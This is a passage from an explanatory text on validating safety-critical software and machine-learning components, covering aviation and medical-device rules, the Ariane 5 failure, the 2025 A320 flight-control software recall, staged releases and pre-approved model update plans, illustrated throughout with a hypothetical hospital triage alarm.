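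The exemption therefore relies largely on its deadline to limit the risk. The service record counts as evidence only if the software changes did not affect how the computer responds to lightning or radiation, and whether they did is an engineering judgement. Such an exemption is easier to defend than an unwritten tolerance because it records the rule, the worst outcome, the reason for accepting the risk and the date by which the exemption ends. A hospital that accepts a known weakness in its triage alarm could record the same four things.

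The FAA first said the MAX 8 and MAX 9 would need the update too, but withdrew that statement a day later.

### Where the rules for learned components stand

Aviation rules for software assume that developers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. DO-178B allowed a developer to replace one of its objectives with another method that served the same purpose, but Rushby explains why this is difficult. MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure, seems intended to make the tests thorough. Because testers must derive the tests from the requirements, MC/DC also forces developers to write very detailed requirements, and it exposes code that cannot run. DO-178B did not state these purposes, so a substitute could serve one of them but not the others.

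The code that runs a neural network consists mainly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so a handful of tests may achieve full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and still show almost nothing about what the network has learned. Reviewers need other evidence, such as where the training data came from and how the network performs on held-out cases.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in specifying that evidence. In 2024 it published the second edition of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. In November 2025 it published a first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments. It plans to build on that proposal with more detailed provisions for each area of aviation.

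The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard meant to do for trained models what DO-178C does for code. It focuses on models that engineers train in advance and then freeze. A model that kept learning in flight would be much harder to approve, because the version in use would no longer be the one reviewers had examined.

Until such standards become routine, a manufacturer that wants to use a learned component has to negotiate with the authority over what evidence to provide. The FAA records such negotiations in "issue papers". The process is flexible, but each negotiation depends on the few specialists who take part. The review team found inconsistencies in some issue papers for the MAX, along with spelling and grammar errors that it thought might indicate haste.

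In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks companies that make medical devices with AI to submit information about the training and test data, performance in different groups of patients, and plans for monitoring the device in use. The FDA also lets companies seek advance approval for planned model updates. Guidance is not binding, so a company can use other evidence if the reviewers accept it.

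The EU AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. These requirements are broad. For example, whether 84 per cent accuracy is suitable for a triage alarm depends on how nurses handle the other 16 per cent of cases. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the detail.

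According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The delay gives the standards bodies more time, but until those dates providers can release high-risk systems without a conformity assessment under the Act. Existing product safety law still applies to these systems. Aircraft and cars remain mainly under their own approval rules.

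The National Academies think existing methods for software may be adequate for some kinds of machine learning, but perhaps not for generative AI. They also describe work on international standards that apply across industries. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, sets out what engineers should consider when they use AI for a safety function. A companion document, TS 22440, is meant to turn those considerations into requirements, but it was still a draft when the National Academies wrote.

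### Outside review of general-purpose models

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a general-purpose model to get the kind of approval before release that an aircraft gets from the FAA. The main legal duties concern risk assessment, disclosure and access for investigators.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission check a developer's evidence, which readers of published safety reports cannot do, but they do not oblige it to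 check every model.

A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act. Developers who sign it agree to seek independent evaluations of models that could pose the most serious risks, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on a new model before or when they release it, and notify the state of serious incidents. They must say how far they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. Illinois took up compulsory outside review in SB 315.

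The value of a compulsory audit depends on what the auditor has to check. If she checks only whether the developer followed its own safety plan, she can give a good report on a model with a danger the plan does not mention. The 737 MAX shows how this happens, since the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had also followed their process. An auditor who can also run her own tests, read internal incident reports and question the plan has a better chance of finding such a danger.

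Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily accepted outside auditors in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. The auditor has no power to stop a release comparable to the FAA's power to withhold an aircraft's certificate when a Boeing engineer refuses to sign on the agency's behalf.

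## Releasing in stages and validating every change

Approval covers the version of a system that people examined, under the conditions they examined it for. The triage team's evidence is about version 4 of the alarm, on the wards of three hospitals, with at most eight patients per nurse. When any of this changes, the team has to work out which evidence still supports the safety claim.

| What changes | Evidence that may still hold | Evidence to collect again |
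|---|---|---|
| A programmer corrects the code that pages nurses | The model's held-out results | Tests of the new code and of everything that uses its output |
| Engineers retrain the model | Tests of sensors and pagers | Results for every patient group, proofs about the network, false alarms and nurses' response to them |
| A fourth hospital installs version 4 | Most tests of the code | The model's results on that hospital's patients, and a ward trial |
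| Each nurse takes on ten patients | Tests of the code and the model | How often nurses answer calls, and what they notice on their rounds |

Teams easily overlook a new hospital or a change in staffing, because nobody has touched the software.

### Tracing the effects of a code change

Change-impact analysis is the search for everything a change could affect. An engineer starts from the changed code and finds every part of the program that calls it, reads data it produces, or depends on its timing. She uses the records that link code to requirements and tests to find which tests to repeat. She then looks for claims in the hazard analysis and the safety case that depend on the changed code.

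The update described earlier smooths the pulse signal and delays it by five minutes. It changes one function, but that function's output goes to the bedside screen, the model and the old warning score that serves as a backup. The model was trained on unsmoothed readings, so its results on held-out data no longer apply. The backup now also reacts five minutes late, so it gives less protection when the model is slow. A team that tested only the smoothing function would find neither problem.

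Regression testing means running the old tests on the new version to see whether anything has stopped working. If the full set takes weeks, engineers use the impact analysis to choose which tests to run first. The FDA's "General Principles of Software Validation" warns that a small local change can have a large effect on the whole system, and requires developers to re-establish validation after every change.

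Tests written before an update check only the old behaviour, so Waymo's could not have caught the school bus fault in its August 2025 update. To catch it, engineers would have had to trace how the new predictions affected the older feature that clears the road for priority vehicles, and write new tests for the two together.

### Ariane 5 and reused code

Unchanged code can also become dangerous when engineers move it to a new setting. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

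The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. One part of it aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that staff could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. On Ariane 5, this part had no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers left it in.

During the flight, this part converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. To save computing time, the developers had left that conversion unchecked, because the number could not exceed that limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same program and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine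 nozzles, which turned the rocket so far against the airflow that it broke apart.

The board found that the requirements for the unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and that nobody had tested the unit under that trajectory. Larger simulations of the flight had used a stand-in for the unit. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure, so a test before launch could have exposed it. A team that reuses code therefore needs to list the assumptions behind it and check each one in the new setting before counting the code's good record as evidence.

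### Why retraining can change any answer

Engineers can trace a changed line of code to the parts of the program that use it, but they can't trace the effects of retraining a model this way. Retraining may adjust all of the model's internal numbers at once, and every answer depends on many of them.

A very small model shows the effect. Suppose that the risk score is a straight line fitted to past patients by least squares, the method that makes the squared errors as small as possible. Three patients had temperatures 0, 1 and 2 degrees above normal, and doctors rated their illness 0, 1 and 2. The best line is

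score = temperature rise

Now the team adds one patient with a rise of 3 degrees and a rating of 7. The best line becomes

score = 2.2 × temperature rise − 0.8

The new record was of a high fever, but it lowered the score for a patient with a normal temperature from 0 to −0.8. A neural network is more flexible than a line, so a new record may have a more local effect, but nobody can list in advance which patients' scores will change.

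An improved average can hide a decline in one group. Suppose that version 4 of the triage model found 264 of 300 deteriorating patients and the retrained version finds 270. The retrained version may find 21 patients that version 4 missed and miss 15 that version 4 found. If 6 of those 15 take beta blockers, and the test set has 15 deteriorating patients who take them, the retrained version finds at most 9 of the patients in that group, or 60 per cent, while the safety claim requires 84 per cent.

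The team should therefore list every patient on whom the two versions disagree and have clinicians read those records. It also needs fresh test patients and has to recheck the alert setting, since the same score may now correspond to a different risk. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model if the procedure starts from different random numbers.

### The A320 software update

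The Airbus A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose and the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) offered airlines a new version of the ELAC software, L104, as a safety improvement. L104 limits how far pilots can raise the nose after some failures disable the normal protections, and it keeps those protections working after some other failures.

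On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency (BEA), gives preliminary information from the US authorities. The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was switching between the plane's elevator aileron computers (ELACs). The crew diverted to Tampa.

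The NTSB has established little beyond the basic facts. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the agency's records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, and eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The record states that Airbus had identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". It does not mention radiation, and it describes the investigation as ongoing.

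Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent to airlines on 28 November, describes a vulnerability in ELACs running L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares". In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. In a public statement on the same day, Airbus (2025) said that analysis of the JetBlue event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Neither document states that a solar flare caused the event.

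Specialists doubt that the Sun was responsible. According to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), researchers at the University of Surrey found that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, said that cosmic rays from outside the solar system can also flip a bit (change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse), but that nobody yet knew whether this had happened. Belgium's space-weather centre, SIDC, considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. Its *Single Event Upset* reports that Airbus tried many scenarios on a test rig and ruled out all the others. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Airbus having thought of every scenario. Examining the computer afterwards may not settle the question, because a flipped bit disappears when the program overwrites it.

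For validation, the more important question is why corrupted data could move the elevators at all. Bit flips are common enough that designers have to assume they will happen. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 an hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory during a solar storm in November 2025, when radiation at cruising altitude was nearly ten times normal. If the flip rate is proportional to radiation, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have one roughly every 170 hours on an ordinary day.

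In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Dewi Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, describes one defence against bit flips. He worked on landing gear software that kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If a flip damaged one copy, the program could detect this and restore the value from another. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and whose data lacked enough protection of this kind, but he accepts that outsiders can only guess.

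EASA attributed the problem to a software update, according to Castanet's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft*. In an exchange with Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin wrote that everyone was astonished that engineers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. He also cited a statement by Thales, which makes the ELAC, that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

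If Daniels is right, L104 could have passed every test against its requirements, because the computer's memory was intact during the tests. To find the fault, testers would have had to corrupt data deliberately while the program ran, a method called fault injection. They could have used change-impact analysis to decide to start with the data that L104 had added.

### Going back to the previous version

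EASA made Airbus's instructions compulsory on the day they appeared. Airlines had to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. According to industry sources cited in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), about two-thirds would need only a brief grounding to load the old software. Mechanics had to replace the computers on aircraft that could not load it directly. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

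The order covered all L104 aircraft with the newer engines. Among older L104 aircraft, it covered only those with certain wingtips or with a function that reduces the load on the wings. Airbus did not explain the difference in its alert, but it means the authorities judged the same software unsafe in some configurations and acceptable in others.

Going back to L103+ also meant losing the safety functions that L104 had added. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of A320s had the new nose-up limit early that year. The choice was still clear, because the limit gives extra protection in a rare emergency, whereas the fault in L104 could cause an emergency on a normal flight. If the fault had been less serious or the new function more valuable, the old version might have been more dangerous.

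EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but lets airlines install later versions that Airbus approves. The directive still calls the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor.

### Silent running, limited use and expansion

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can harm before somebody notices. It usually begins with silent running, in which the new version receives live data alongside the current system but nobody sees or acts on its output. The triage team could run the new version silently for some months, as it would to look for distribution shift at a new hospital, and compare its scores with the current version's. This can reveal missing data, software crashes and differences between hospitals without putting patients at risk.

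Because silent running withholds alarms from nurses, it cannot show how they would respond. It is also less informative for a system whose actions affect its surroundings. For example, if new driving software would have braked earlier than the current software did, the cars behind would have reacted differently, so the recorded traffic does not show what would have happened next.

The hospitals might then begin limited use by switching two wards to the new version and keeping the old score running as a backup. At least one should be a busy ward with ordinary staffing, because a ward of enthusiastic volunteers would give too favourable a result. If the two wards do well, the team expands to six and then to all wards, waiting at each step long enough for any harm to become apparent.

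The team should write its stopping rules before the first ward switches over. People who have worked on a version for a year can find an innocent explanation for almost any bad case. For the alarm, the rules might be:

- Stop at once if a patient comes to harm after the software fails to deliver a call.
- Stop if 16 of the first 1,000 calls go to the wrong nurse.
- Stop if nurses take more than five minutes to answer over a tenth of the calls in any week.
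- The senior nurse on duty can return her ward to the old score without asking anyone, and staff practise doing so before the release.

### How large a pilot has to be

Suppose the current version sends 1 per cent of calls to the wrong nurse, and the team wants to know whether an update has doubled that rate. In 1,000 calls, the team would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. Chance can produce more or fewer, so the team sets a limit of 16 errors, which an unchanged system would reach no more than 5 per cent of the time. It then calculates how often a system with the doubled rate would reach that limit.

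| Calls in the pilot | Expected errors at 1% | Expected errors at 2% | Stop at | Chance of stopping if the rate is still 1% | Chance of stopping if it has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

A pilot with 300 calls would miss a doubled error rate more often than not. A pilot with 1,000 calls would have a good chance of detecting it. At ten calls a day per ward, two wards would reach 1,000 calls in 50 days. The team can stop early if a sixteenth error occurs, without raising the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

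The team would learn almost nothing about rare events from the same pilot. If the alarm freezes once in a million calls, the team would need about 3 million calls for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one freeze. With the same limit of 16, they would need 10 million calls to tell a rate of one freeze in a million from a rate of two in a million.

L104 shows why a staged release can miss a rare fault. Suppose 3,000 aircraft had flown with it for an average of one year, at 3,000 hours a year each. The one known event would then have occurred in 9 million flight hours. At that rate, a first stage of 100 aircraft for three months would have covered 75,000 hours, with less than a 1 per cent chance of such an event. Only analysis and deliberate fault injection could realistically have found the problem before the wider release.

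Staging works much better against common failures than against rare ones. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 disabled 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of them first, about 85,000 would have failed, and it could have stopped the release there.

### Approving model updates in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model often counts as such a change. In December 2022 Congress allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA completed its guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

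The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release an update that follows it without another submission. The company may not release an update under the plan if it fails the agreed tests. The device must also keep its intended use.

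A plan for the triage alarm might allow the maker to retrain the model every six months on new records from the same kinds of ward, using the same inputs. Each new version would have to find at least 84 per cent of deteriorating patients in a fresh test set, overall and in every named group, without raising more false alarms. Adding a blood test as an input, or extending the alarm to children, would fall outside the plan.

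The main argument for these plans is that a frozen model can also become unsafe as patients, drugs and equipment change. If every correction needs a new review, manufacturers have a reason to postpone corrections or save them up for one large release. A plan also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so the manufacturer cannot choose a convenient one afterwards.

However, the FDA approves a test method without seeing future results, so it relies on the company to follow the method honestly and to notice when the method no longer suits the wards. Small losses can also add up. If a plan lets each version do one percentage point worse than the last, a model that starts at 88 per cent could fall to 83 after five updates, below the required 84, even though every update passed. The plan should therefore compare each version with a fixed minimum as well as with its predecessor.

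These plans are easiest to defend for repeated retraining on the same kind of data, where the risks are fairly familiar and the manufacturer can repeat the same test. They are much weaker for changes whose effects nobody has seen, because the manufacturer has to guess which tests would expose a new problem. Hospitals also need notice of each update so they can run it silently on their own patients before relying on it.

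### Reports from use and orders to go back

Rare failures may become visible only after release, so somebody has to report them. In the United States, device manufacturers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but when a very sick patient dies, staff may attribute the death to the illness and not recognise a silent alarm as a malfunction. The triage team should check every unexpected death and cardiac arrest against the alarm's records, whether or not anyone has complained.

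A report is more useful if it includes the software version and the recorded data. JetBlue used flight data to identify the second ELAC as the cause, according to its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Mechanics replaced the ELAC, found no further faults and cleared the system for service. If the inquiry had ended there, the problem would have seemed limited to one defective part. Four weeks later, Airbus identified a weakness in software that thousands of other aircraft were using.

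Who can order a return to an older software version depends on the industry. Airbus could issue instructions, but only a directive from EASA, which oversees the A320's design, could make them legally binding in Europe. Other countries then issue their own orders. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) adopted EASA's requirements for US aircraft, about 550 of which might need the change. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period because of the danger.

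Manufacturers carry out most medical device recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. A hospital can switch off its own alarm without waiting for a recall, provided it has a fallback.

Operators cannot always return to an older software version. The A320 could still run L103+, but the 737 MAX 10 cannot run any flight management software older than version 14. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model over the internet may also be unable to go back, because the supplier can withdraw the old version when it introduces a new one. The hospital's contract should therefore fix the version and require the supplier to give notice before any change and keep the old version available until the new one has passed the hospital's own tests.
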